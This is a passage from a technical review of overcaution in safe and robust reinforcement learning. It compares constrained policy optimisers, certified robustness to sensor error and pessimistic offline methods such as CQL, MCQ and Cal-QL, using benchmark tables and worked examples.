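| Car Goal | −0.73 / 0.82 | −1.9 / 0.89 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.4 / 0.66 |
| Hopper Velocity | 880 / 1.0 | 4.2 / 1.0 | 72 / 0.60 | 860 / 1.0 |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 / 0.99 | −18 / 0.97 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 48 / 0.98 |

CPO's reward clearly collapsed on Point Goal. Its average reward was negative, yet 14% of its episodes had a violation. A robot that stood still would have done better on both counts. CPO's average cost was 9.3 per episode, or about 66 for each episode that had a violation, perhaps because the robot sometimes lingered in a hazard zone.

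Videos of the trained robots are consistent with this. On Car Goal, robots trained with CPO or C-TRPO kept away from the area with the goals and hazards. On Car Circle, they moved back and forth near the centre and earned only part of the reward. On Swimmer Velocity, they sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place. The Car robot trained with SB-TRPO slowly steered around hazards on its way to the goal, which looks much more like useful caution.

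On Car Circle, Point Push and Swimmer Velocity, SB-TRPO earned much more reward than CPO with about the same safety probability, so CPO's extra caution there added almost no safety. The results on the other navigation tasks are less clear. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of episodes, more than twice CPO's rate. If a single violation means a serious accident, neither robot is acceptable, but the one that avoids the task does less harm.

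### The hopper that learned anyway

A zero limit and reward-blind recovery steps don't always stall learning. In Hopper Velocity, CPO earned a reward of 880 with no violations, about the same as SB-TRPO. One likely reason is that an untrained one-legged robot can't move fast enough to break the speed limit. CPO can therefore start with ordinary updates that pursue reward, and the robot can break the limit only once it has learned to hop. In Goal tasks, a robot can run into hazards before it has learned anything.

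Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, but well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. But this can't fully explain the difference, because CPO also failed on Swimmer Velocity and Car Circle.

A robot trained with C-TRPO earned only 4.2 points on Hopper Velocity, with almost no cost. The hopper normally earns about one point for each step it stays upright, so this robot probably fell over almost immediately. The cost measures only speed, so the robot counted as extremely safe even though a fall might have broken a real one.

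CPO and C-TRPO had the same limit and both use recovery steps, so the limit alone can't explain why only one learned to hop. The barrier may be responsible. It is meant to keep a policy's cost some distance below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero because cost can't be negative.

### Earlier benchmarks with near-zero costs

Before SB-TRPO, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already warned in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023) that when the limit on an episode's total cost is close to zero, an agent often either stops improving or still exceeds the limit. They instead limited the predicted future cost in every state to 0.1.

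Zhang and colleagues argue that such a strict limit need not cause overcaution. If a racing car can always avoid an obstacle by reacting 20 steps ahead, making it look further ahead won't change its best route. Their method, USL, first trains a policy with a fixed penalty, then corrects each proposed action until its predicted cost is low enough. The table compares USL with TD3, an ordinary algorithm that ignores costs. The violation rate is the share of time steps with a violation.

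| Task | Reward, TD3 | Reward, USL | Violation rate, TD3 | Violation rate, USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 1,382 | 966 | 95.3% | 0.6% |
| Point robot driving to a goal | 13.7 | 6.4 | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past another | 0.16 | 0.96 | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| Car driving in traffic | 0.80 | 0.73 | 3.8% | 0.9% |

USL's caution was mostly useful. In the cube task, it even improved the arm's performance, perhaps because hitting the other cube spoiled the push. The Point robot lost more than half its reward, but its performance didn't collapse. These results are less strict than they look. A violation rate of 1.5% would mean about 15 violations in 1,000 steps, so many of those episodes could fail Wagner and colleagues' test, which allows no violations.

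The policy should learn to avoid violations before a correction adjusts its actions, because the small corrections worked well only when the proposed action was already close to a safe one. In an extra experiment, the four-legged robot broke its speed limit on 38.9% of steps with the correction alone, 5.1% with the penalty alone, and 0.6% with both.

### The limit or the optimiser

Loose bounds can't explain the collapsed rewards that Wagner and colleagues reported, because the simulator counts costs exactly and CPO never uses its loose guarantee. The algorithms rely on learned estimates of future cost, and an overestimate could have the same effect as a loose bound. But when Wagner and colleagues replaced the networks that make these estimates with observed outcomes, CPO's average reward went from −1.5 to −1.8 on Point Goal and from −0.92 to −0.89 on Car Goal. Overestimates are therefore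 unlikely to be the main cause.

The remaining possible explanations for the caution are the zero limit and the optimiser. To test the limit, Wagner and colleagues raised it to 15 for the existing algorithms. On Car Circle and the Velocity tasks, the robots committed more violations but earned little extra reward. If the limit had been holding them back, their rewards should have risen substantially. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell, so the limit accounts for some of the caution there.

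Results at the usual limit of 25 help show how much. The table gives average reward and cost on the hardest Point Goal level. The runs with no limit or a limit of 25 come from *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of the OmniSafe software library. They used different code and half as many training steps as the zero-limit runs, so small differences mean little.

| Algorithm | Cost limit | Reward | Cost |
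|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, which ignores costs | None | 25.6 | 202 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 4.6 | 26 |
| CPO | 25 | 2.5 | 41 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.1 | 17 |
| CPO | 0 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 0 | 2.4 | 18 |

CPO had already lost most of its reward at a limit of 25, and tightening the limit to zero took away about 4 more points. SB-TRPO, with a target of zero, earned about as much reward as CPO did with a limit of 25, and incurred less than half the safety cost. A better optimiser therefore recovered about as much of CPO's lost reward as loosening the limit to 25 did, with fewer violations.

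Even at a limit of 25, some of the loss seems avoidable. In other OmniSafe runs, the episode ended as soon as the robot had used up its allowance. With this rule, TRPO earned a reward of 8.6 on the same task at a cost of exactly 25, compared with 4.6 for TRPO-Lagrangian, although TRPO's results varied widely between runs. On Hopper Velocity, the same rule gave a reward of 1,646 at an average cost of 0.42. That reward is almost twice what CPO and SB-TRPO earned under a zero limit, so the robot can hop much faster than it learned to with either method and still keep costs very low.

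Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update on Car Circle and the direction in which reward rises fastest. A small update at less than 90 degrees should raise reward, and one at more than 90 degrees should lower it. Most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at about 90 degrees or more, which suggests that these algorithms spent much of their training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. They were less closely aligned with reducing cost than CPO's were, but still reduced it.

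Varying the safety bias isolates the optimiser's effect even better, because the limit, the costs and the tasks stay the same. As Wagner and colleagues raised this bias, $\beta$, from 0.6 to 0.9, safety probability rose and reward fell along an almost straight line. Most of the existing algorithms fell below that line or had negative rewards. How strongly each update favours safety can therefore determine how cautious a robot becomes, even when the designers' requirements stay the same.

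The optimiser seems to be the main cause on Car Circle and the Velocity tasks. On the harder navigation tasks, the strict limit also contributes, and no algorithm came close to perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare costs and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend adding safeguards when deploying a trained robot.

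## Control policies certified against sensor error

Robots in a simulator usually get perfect sensor readings, but a real robot may misjudge a distance by half a metre, or an attacker may tamper with its camera image. Researchers treat both as small changes to the policy's input, which lets them reuse the sound bounds developed for image classifiers. In the standard setup, the robot's observation is off by at most $\epsilon$. The robot picks an action from this faulty observation, but the action's effect depends on the true state.

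A robot's mistakes affect what happens next, unlike those of a classifier that handles one image at a time. A certificate for a robot might guarantee that, despite sensor error, its next action stays the same, its total reward stays above some threshold, or it never enters an unsafe state. These guarantees encourage quite different kinds of caution.

### Intervals around the value of each action

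Many policies estimate the value of each action, the total reward expected after taking it, and choose the action with the highest value. For sensor errors of up to $\epsilon$, interval bound propagation computes an interval that contains each action's estimated value. If the lower end of one action's interval is above the upper ends of all the others, no error within that limit can change the choice.

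Suppose the delivery robot measures the gap between two people as $x$ metres, with an error of up to 0.5 metres. Advancing is worth $4x - 4$, and waiting is worth 1 whatever the gap. At a reading of 2 metres, the true gap is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, so the exact interval for advancing is $[2, 6]$. This lies above 1, so the robot can safely prefer to advance. A bound that is twice as wide gives $[0, 8]$, which includes the value of waiting.

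*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines several methods, including CARRL, which resolves such overlaps by taking the action whose interval has the highest lower end. If the robot ignored sensor error, it would advance at any reading above 1.25 metres. With exact intervals it needs a reading above 1.75 metres, and with the loose ones, above 2.25. The sensor error justifies the first extra half metre, but the second comes only from slack. Slack doesn't affect the interval for waiting, because the value of waiting doesn't depend on the reading. Loose intervals therefore favour actions whose values depend less on what the robot senses.

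Another method, RADIAL, uses the intervals in training. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) describes it as widening the margin between the lower end of the preferred action's interval and the upper ends of the others. A network can widen this margin by learning bigger differences between good and bad actions, or by making all its values depend less on the observation. The second way narrows every interval but may discard information that the task needs.

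### A perfect certificate for a constant policy

Taken to its limit, this gives a policy that outputs the same action everywhere, like the classifier that gives every image the same answer. No sensor error can affect it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove a bound that makes this explicit. If a policy's cost is within a limit $d$ when its sensors are accurate, then its cost under sensor errors is at most

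$$d + \frac{2CL\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big)\big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p\big).$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $C$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $p$ is the largest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. For a constant policy $L = 0$, so the added term is zero however large the error is.

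For a policy that reacts to its surroundings, the bound is extremely loose. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 1$, and an error can shift the action probabilities by at most one percentage point, so that $L\epsilon = 0.01$. The added term is then about 980, although no policy can have a total cost above 100. Liu and colleagues don't train on this bound. Training on it without a reward to balance it would push the policy towards ignoring its sensors.

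The certificate also covers only the cost that sensor errors add. A robot that always drives straight ahead has $L = 0$ too, and bad readings don't add to the danger it already poses.

Liu and colleagues' experiments produced robots that came close to this limiting case. Some of their methods penalise a policy for changing its action probabilities when an attack alters the observation, and others train the policy on attacked observations. The table shows two tasks in which the penalty failed badly under an attack designed to make the cost as high as possible.

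| Task | Training | Reward without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone running | Ordinary | 346 | 79 |
| Drone running | Penalty for changing actions | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drone running | Attacked observations | 263 | 3.0 |
| Four-legged robot circling | Ordinary | 187 | 67 |
| Four-legged robot circling | Penalty for changing actions | 0.65 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot circling | Attacked observations | 122 | 1.9 |

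The robots trained with the penalty had the best safety figures but did essentially nothing. Training on attacked observations removed nearly all of the added safety violations and kept at least 65% of the reward, so most of the task could be done safely. When ranking methods by safety, Liu and colleagues sensibly exclude any robot that earns less than 30% of the ordinary reward.

A loose upper bound can't explain these collapses, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The penalty alone doesn't explain them either, because rewards on the same tasks were 339 and 198 when a different attack set the penalty. Optimisation most likely failed. Policies that earned less reward weren't always safer. When the four-legged robot had to run between two boundaries, one version of the penalty cut its reward by 84% and raised its cost from 1.3 to 6.6 when there was no attack.

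### Deleting weights improves the bound

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied what happens to a certificate when engineers *prune* a policy network, which means setting some of its weights to zero. They bound the reward that a policy can lose to sensor errors by a constant times $\tilde L\epsilon$. For standard components such as ReLUs,

$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\,\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}.$$

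Each factor measures the size of one layer's weights. $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the other two norms are the largest column and row sums of their absolute values. Deleting a weight can't increase any of these norms, so it can't make the bound worse. If pruning deletes every weight in a layer, the bound is zero and the policy is constant.

The theorem is about the bound, and a policy can become less robust even as its bound falls. For the small network that subtracts one copy of $x$ from another, the true sensitivity is 0, while $\tilde L = \sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 2$. Deleting one of the two output weights stops the copies from cancelling, which raises the true sensitivity to 1 but lowers $\tilde L$ to about 1.41.

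Even an exact version of this certificate would not reveal a collapse in performance. It bounds only the difference between a policy's rewards with and without sensor errors, which is zero for a policy that earns nothing in either case.

Pedley and colleagues gradually pruned the policies of three simulated walking robots during training and tested them under four attacks. At the best level of pruning, performance under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of an unpruned policy. The one-legged Hopper became more robust until about 40% of its weights had been removed, and HalfCheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70%. Walker2d's robustness rose at first, then collapsed beyond 50%. The gains were smaller and less consistent against an attack that targeted low-value states.

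The collapse doesn't contradict the theorem, since training between pruning steps can enlarge the remaining weights. Pedley and colleagues also accept that the bound can be loose. But the Walker2d policy wasn't trained to minimise the bound, so its collapse probably comes from losing weights needed for the task. Moderate pruning was useful, but the certificate didn't show where to stop, and an engineer who chose the pruning level by it alone would delete everything.

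### Certified and actual rewards

CROP is a set of methods for certifying policies after training. Wu and colleagues applied it to policies trained with nine existing methods and used several bounds on the same policies, which helps distinguish a weak policy from a weak bound.

Two of the bounds add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation over a run of $H$ steps. One takes the average score of these noisy runs and subtracts

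$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{H},$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. The other guarantees that the median score under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the noisy scores, namely $\Phi(-\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

In the video game Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. With $H = 500$, $\sigma = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first bound subtracts 25 points from the average, which makes even a perfect player look like a possible loser. The second bound uses the 23rd percentile. If the policy is ahead in four noisy runs out of five, it must still be ahead in at least half of the attacked runs. The policy and the size of the error are the same, and only the bound differs. (Neither guarantee covers an attacker who adapts during the run.)

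A more precise method traces every sequence of actions that sensor errors could cause and finds the lowest total reward. Its running time can grow exponentially, so it suits only short runs. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps in Pong and Freeway, and 10 in two other environments where the policy earns rewards at nearly every step. For the policies with strong certificates, the certified reward often equalled the reward under actual attacks. In Pong, however, the method could certify a non-zero reward only for small errors. Some policies with identical rewards under attack had very different certificates, so a weak certificate doesn't prove that a policy is fragile. The attacks were a check on the bounds and reveal little about robustness to larger or different disturbances.

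A certificate that the action won't change can also be a poor guide to where the danger is. In Pong, the largest sensor error that provably left a policy's action unchanged was small while the ball flew towards the opponent and grew as the ball approached the policy's own paddle. Wu and colleagues explain that the player's moves hardly matter while the ball is heading away. Forcing the policy to be equally insensitive everywhere would therefore waste effort on moments when changing the action does little harm.

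Policies for Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, had much stronger certificates than policies for Pong. Policies from three of the training methods kept their normal Freeway scores even with noise four times as large as the full range of brightness, although each policy averaged its values over 10,000 noisy copies of each frame. Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is a more stable game. One possible reason is that walking forward nearly all the time scores fairly well in Freeway, whereas a Pong paddle that ignores the ball loses. A Freeway policy could therefore earn a strong certificate while barely using the image.

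### Intervals over many steps

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, train policies on interval bounds that span several steps. Their method, CAROL, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then passes intervals through the policy and the model in turn and adds up the lowest possible rewards. Training penalises the policy if this total falls too far below the policy's normal reward.

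Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a system that starts at 1. The policy's action equals its observation, and the reward at each step is the state plus the action. Each new state is the old state plus the action plus random noise that averages zero. Without sensor errors, the average total reward over two steps is 6. With errors of up to 0.5, the intervals bound it between 4 and 8. The lower bound is exact, because an attacker who lowers both readings by 0.5 achieves it.

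The same calculation can give very loose bounds for a policy that corrects its own mistakes. Suppose a robot should return to position 0 and always moves by minus its observed position, with no random noise. After each step its true position is minus the latest sensor error, so it stays within 0.5 of the target. Plain intervals treat the position and the action as unrelated, so they miss the cancellation of errors that feedback control relies on. Their range grows from ±0.5 after one step to ±1.5, ±3.5 and ±7.5 after the next three. A robot that starts at 1 and never moves keeps an interval of zero width, although it never gets closer to the target.

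CAROL's policies didn't freeze, however. The table gives average rewards without attack and under an attack that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible. MBPO is the ordinary algorithm that CAROL builds on. SA-PPO limits how far an error can change each action.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
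| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL's caution was mostly useful. Without an attack, it earned more reward than MBPO on Ant and fell far behind only on HalfCheetah, where its rewards varied widely. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the slack in the bounds and the robustness requirement separately, so it's unclear which caused the drop on HalfCheetah.

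The certificates were much more limited. CAROL had better certified returns than the other methods, but only for sensor errors of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the errors used in training and in the attacks. Ant had no good certificate at 10 steps, nor HalfCheetah at 20, though episodes in these tasks can last 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated effect of the attacks and to intervals that become looser over time. The robots withstood errors far larger than the certified ones, but within the range used in training.

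### Certifying safety separately from reward

A guaranteed minimum reward can miss the most dangerous errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car earns reward for speed and receives a separate penalty for speeding. An attack designed to raise the reward increased it from 561 to 625, but the penalty rose from 0.16 to 184. A certificate that the reward stays above 500 would still have held.

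Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik argue that reward should measure performance in normal conditions and a certificate should cover safety under attack, since attacks are rare and efficiency hardly matters during one. Their method works out which actions a sensor error could cause, simulates each one, and repeats this from each resulting state. It returns an error size that provably can't lead to an unsafe state within 5, 10 or 15 steps.

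This certificate is harder to satisfy by ignoring the sensors. A car that keeps its lane and speed whatever it sees will often crash without any attack, and its certified error is then zero. The policy can also change its actions as long as every result is safe. A constant policy that is safe would still get a perfect certificate, so the normal reward needs to be measured separately.

The experiments used three simulated driving tasks. Policies with no robust training had high normal rewards but no meaningful safety certificate. Standard adversarial training didn't produce one either, and it often lowered the reward. RADIAL, which uses interval bounds on action values, was among the best in some cases and did relatively poorly in others. The most consistent method combined RADIAL with a separate interval-based loss for the part of the network that locates other vehicles. It did well on both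 reward and certification in all three tasks, so strong certificates didn't require giving up the task. But Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik changed the training method as a whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slack in the bounds.

### Loose and tight limits on sensitivity

The clearest evidence about slack comes from *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), in which Barbara, Wang and Manchester built policies with a *Lipschitz bound*, a fixed limit on how fast the outputs can change with the inputs.

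Several types of network layer can enforce such a limit, some much more conservatively than others. Spectral normalisation scales each layer so that it stretches no input by more than a factor of 1, then multiplies these factors to bound the whole network. The network reaches this bound only if every layer stretches the same input as much as possible. Such an input may not exist, so the network's real sensitivity can be far below the limit. The Cayley layer removes much of this gap by preserving the length of every input. The Sandwich layer uses a more refined bound that accounts for several parts of the network together.

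Barbara and colleagues trained Pong policies with each type of layer, using the same algorithm and settings. The measured sensitivity below is the highest they found by searching, so the true value may be higher.

| Type of layer | Measured sensitivity at limit 10 | Score at limit 10 | Score at limit 20 | Score at limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 2.8 | −19.4 | −18.7 | 14.8 |
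| Almost-orthogonal | 3.0 | −16.9 | −9.3 | 8.9 |
| Cayley | 9.0 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 6.9 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

An ordinary network with no limit scored 20.1 and had a measured sensitivity of 738. At a limit of 10, the two loosely bounded policies lost almost every point, while the two tightly bounded ones played nearly as well as the ordinary network. All four had to meet the same limit, so strictness can't explain the difference.

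Pong does not seem to need a very sensitive policy. A Sandwich policy with a limit of 5 had a measured sensitivity of 4.2 and scored 17.5, while a policy with spectral normalisation and a limit of 20 had a measured sensitivity of 6.1 and scored −18.7. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the conservative layers can represent only a small set of very smooth networks, none of which plays well. Loose bounds may not be the whole explanation, because the conservative layers also learned very slowly at higher limits. Although Cayley had the tighter bound at a limit of 10, Sandwich played better, probably because it can represent more kinds of network.

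The benefits of a tight limit extended to other kinds of disturbance. Compared with the ordinary network, the Sandwich policy with a limit of 10 withstood nearly twice as much random noise before it lost, and over five times as large an attack on individual pixels. Spectral normalisation with a limit of 60 gave a policy that barely won its normal games and lost under smaller disturbances than the ordinary network could handle. Its narrow winning margin may partly explain this, but its lower sensitivity didn't make it more robust.

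Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to swing up a pendulum and balance it. A Sandwich policy with a limit of 4 earned −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network. When the readings arrived a tenth of a second late, the Sandwich policy could still keep the pendulum upright, but the ordinary policy could not. The Sandwich policy had not trained with delays, so its caution carried over usefully to an unfamiliar problem. Tightening the limit to 3 hurt performance. The requirement itself had probably become too strict, because the best policy for this task has to switch abruptly between pushing left and right.

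## Agents that assume the worst about what they have not seen

Where mistakes are expensive or dangerous, designers may have only a record of what people or machines did. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent on such a record. Unlike a simulated robot, the agent can't find out that an action is bad by trying it during training. It still has to judge actions that the record hardly covers, and many methods make it assume that those actions are bad.

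### Why unseen actions look too good

Most offline methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step, training moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent would choose there. The agent chooses $a'$ because its estimate is high. If the record has no example of that action, the estimate is a neural network's guess, and nothing in the data corrects it, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Some guesses are far too high, the agent picks exactly those, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. An agent that could practise would try the action and see the poor result.

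In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained agents on recorded movements of the one-legged Hopper robot. Even when they used the common precaution of training two networks and taking the lower of their estimates, the average estimate on one record was about 26 trillion too high.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value that grows with the uncertainty about that action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent then avoids poorly covered actions even if their true value is high. The penalty is meant to give a lower bound on value, the counterpart of an upper bound on harm. The bound's slack is the amount by which it understates the true value.

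### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), adds one term to the usual training loss:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour in the record. The new term lowers the values of actions the agent favours and raises the values of recorded ones. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how pessimistic the agent is. If a table stores every value exactly, the solution is

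$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

An action that the agent takes four times as often as the record does loses $3\alpha$. An action that it takes less often gains a little, so the estimate for a single action can be too high. The lower bound holds only for the average over the agent's own choices, where each step subtracts

$$\alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s) - \pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}.$$

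This amount is zero if the agent copies the record and grows as the agent departs from the record. With limited data, $\alpha$ must also be large enough to outweigh errors in the estimated rewards. Kumar and colleagues proved the bound for tables and some simpler kinds of function, but not for the deep networks they used in practice.

### Two crossings

Suppose a delivery robot learns from the logs of an older robot, which passed through a square and a road junction on every trip. At each place, the older robot could advance or take a detour worth 6. It advanced at the square on 20% of trips, and the value of advancing there, estimated from the logs, is 10, which is correct. It advanced at the junction on only 1% of trips. Those few trips happened to go well, so the estimated value of advancing there is 11, but the true value is −20 because of the traffic.

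Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL in effect maximises estimated reward minus the penalty for departing from the record. If the older robot advanced with probability $b$, and advancing seems to be worth $g$ more than the detour, the new robot advances with probability

$$p = b + \frac{g\,b(1-b)}{2\alpha},$$

up to a maximum of 1.

| Coefficient $\alpha$ | Advances at the square | Advances at the junction | True reward from both |
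|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −10.0 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 7% | 14.1 |
| 20 | 22% | 1% | 12.6 |

Without pessimism, the robot drives into traffic. A small pessimism coefficient mostly prevents this because the junction logs contain so few examples of advancing. It still lets the robot improve on the older robot at the square. A large coefficient makes the robot repeat the recorded behaviour at both places, so an overcautious robot in this setting is only as safe as the behaviour it imitates.

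At the square, with $\alpha = 20$, the lower bound on the robot's reward is only 0.03 below its true value. For a robot that always advanced, the bound would be 80 below. As with interval-trained networks, anyone checking the finished robot would find almost no slack in the bound, although slack is what stopped the robot from advancing.

### A tighter and a looser bound on the same records

Kumar and colleagues also trained agents without the term that raises the values of recorded actions. The bound then holds for each action separately, but it is much looser. The table compares the two versions on three Hopper records. "Gap" is the predicted value minus the true one.

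| Source of the record | Gap, CQL | Gap, looser version | Reward, CQL | Reward, looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | −7.5 | −156.7 | 1,866 | 1,028 |
| A mixture of policies | −10.9 | −22.9 | 1,563 | 865 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3,628 | 3,610 |

The looser bound reduced the reward by about 45% on two records and almost not at all on the third, so the size of the gap doesn't predict the loss. In an exact table of values, dropping the term would lower every action's value by the same amount at each step, which would leave the ranking of the actions unchanged in a task that never ends. So the lost reward must come from something else, such as the way neural networks learn from very low values. Hopper's episodes also end when it falls, and a fixed deduction per step makes short episodes look better than they are.

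Choosing the coefficient $\alpha$ is difficult too. In one version of CQL, $\alpha$ rises automatically whenever the agent's favoured actions look better than the recorded ones by more than a set allowance. With an allowance of 2, $\alpha$ sometimes reached the millions and the estimated values fell as low as −1 million. On some records of human demonstrations, an allowance of 10 let the estimates rise above 1 million, while an allowance of 5 worked. The runaway growth of $\alpha$ at an allowance of 2 resembles that of a Lagrangian multiplier under a zero limit.

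Even so, CQL's pessimism was mostly useful. Trained on data from one mediocre policy, CQL scored 58.0, while an ordinary algorithm without pessimism scored 0.8. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

### Milder pessimism

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an unseen action needs to be valued only slightly below the best recorded one. Their method, MCQ, trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. This network proposes ten actions for each state, and MCQ uses the highest value among them as the target for unseen actions. The target can be above an unseen action's true value, so MCQ no longer guarantees a lower bound, much as the best training methods for certified classifiers use less than the full interval bound.

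Lyu and colleagues compared MCQ with CQL on 15 records of three simulated robots. Each figure below is an average over the three robots.

| Source of the record | CQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Mediocre policy | 57.8 | 77.9 |
| Experience from training a mediocre policy | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 96.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert policy | 100.4 | 104.9 |

The average over all 15 records rose from 67.3 to 79.2. MCQ gained least on the expert records, as expected if CQL's main fault is staying too close to the recorded behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported a similar pattern with mixtures of expert and random data, where CQL's score fell as the random share grew. The comparison may favour MCQ somewhat, because Lyu and colleagues tuned its main setting, which weighs recorded actions against unseen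 ones, for each task. When they gave unseen actions half the weight or more, the estimated values collapsed, so MCQ can become too pessimistic as well.

A loose bound can also do damage that stays hidden until the agent starts to practise. Suppose an agent's policy is worth 10, but its pessimistic estimate is −30. If the agent tries a poor action and receives 2, it concludes that this action is far better than its usual choice. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports such "unlearning" in CQL agents, whose performance dropped when practice began and recovered only as their estimates rose to a realistic level.

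Their remedy changes one line of CQL. The penalty stops pushing a value down once it falls below $V^{\mu}(s)$, the value of the recorded behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

With practice, CQL's average score over 11 tasks rose from 42 to 71, while Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. On a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. This is good evidence that looseness caused much of the damage, since Cal-QL mainly limits how far the estimates can fall below the truth. Cal-QL's advantage depended on the data. In one maze, the two methods performed about equally after learning from varied data, but after learning from narrow data, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered.

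Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for imitating recorded actions to the update of the value estimates, and report better results than strong earlier methods. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn from long stretches of the record instead of single steps. Their estimates are for a policy that follows the record with probability $\lambda$ and the agent's own policy otherwise. When values are stored in a table and computed exactly, this multiplies the average penalty per step by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ halves it. Kim and Oh report that their method consistently outperforms single-step methods and works over a wide range of the penalty weight $\alpha$, whereas CQL is very sensitive to it. Their method also avoids the drop in performance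 when practice begins. But the mixture also pulls towards the record, so some of the caution remains in a different form.

Researchers tested CQL, MCQ and Cal-QL in the same environments that produced the records, and Nakamoto and colleagues leave practice on a different task to future work. We therefore don't know whether pessimism would protect these agents in a changed environment. CQL gives some reason to doubt it, because its penalty lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states and does not directly address unfamiliar states.

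### Rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that can forbid an action outright, whereas pessimistic values only discourage it. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a probability, which changes as observations come in, and each gives its own estimate of the chance that an action will cause harm. The guardrail takes the highest estimate from any plausible theory and rejects the action if that estimate exceeds a limit $C$. It doesn't average the estimates because an average could miss a danger if the true theory is one of the less probable ones.

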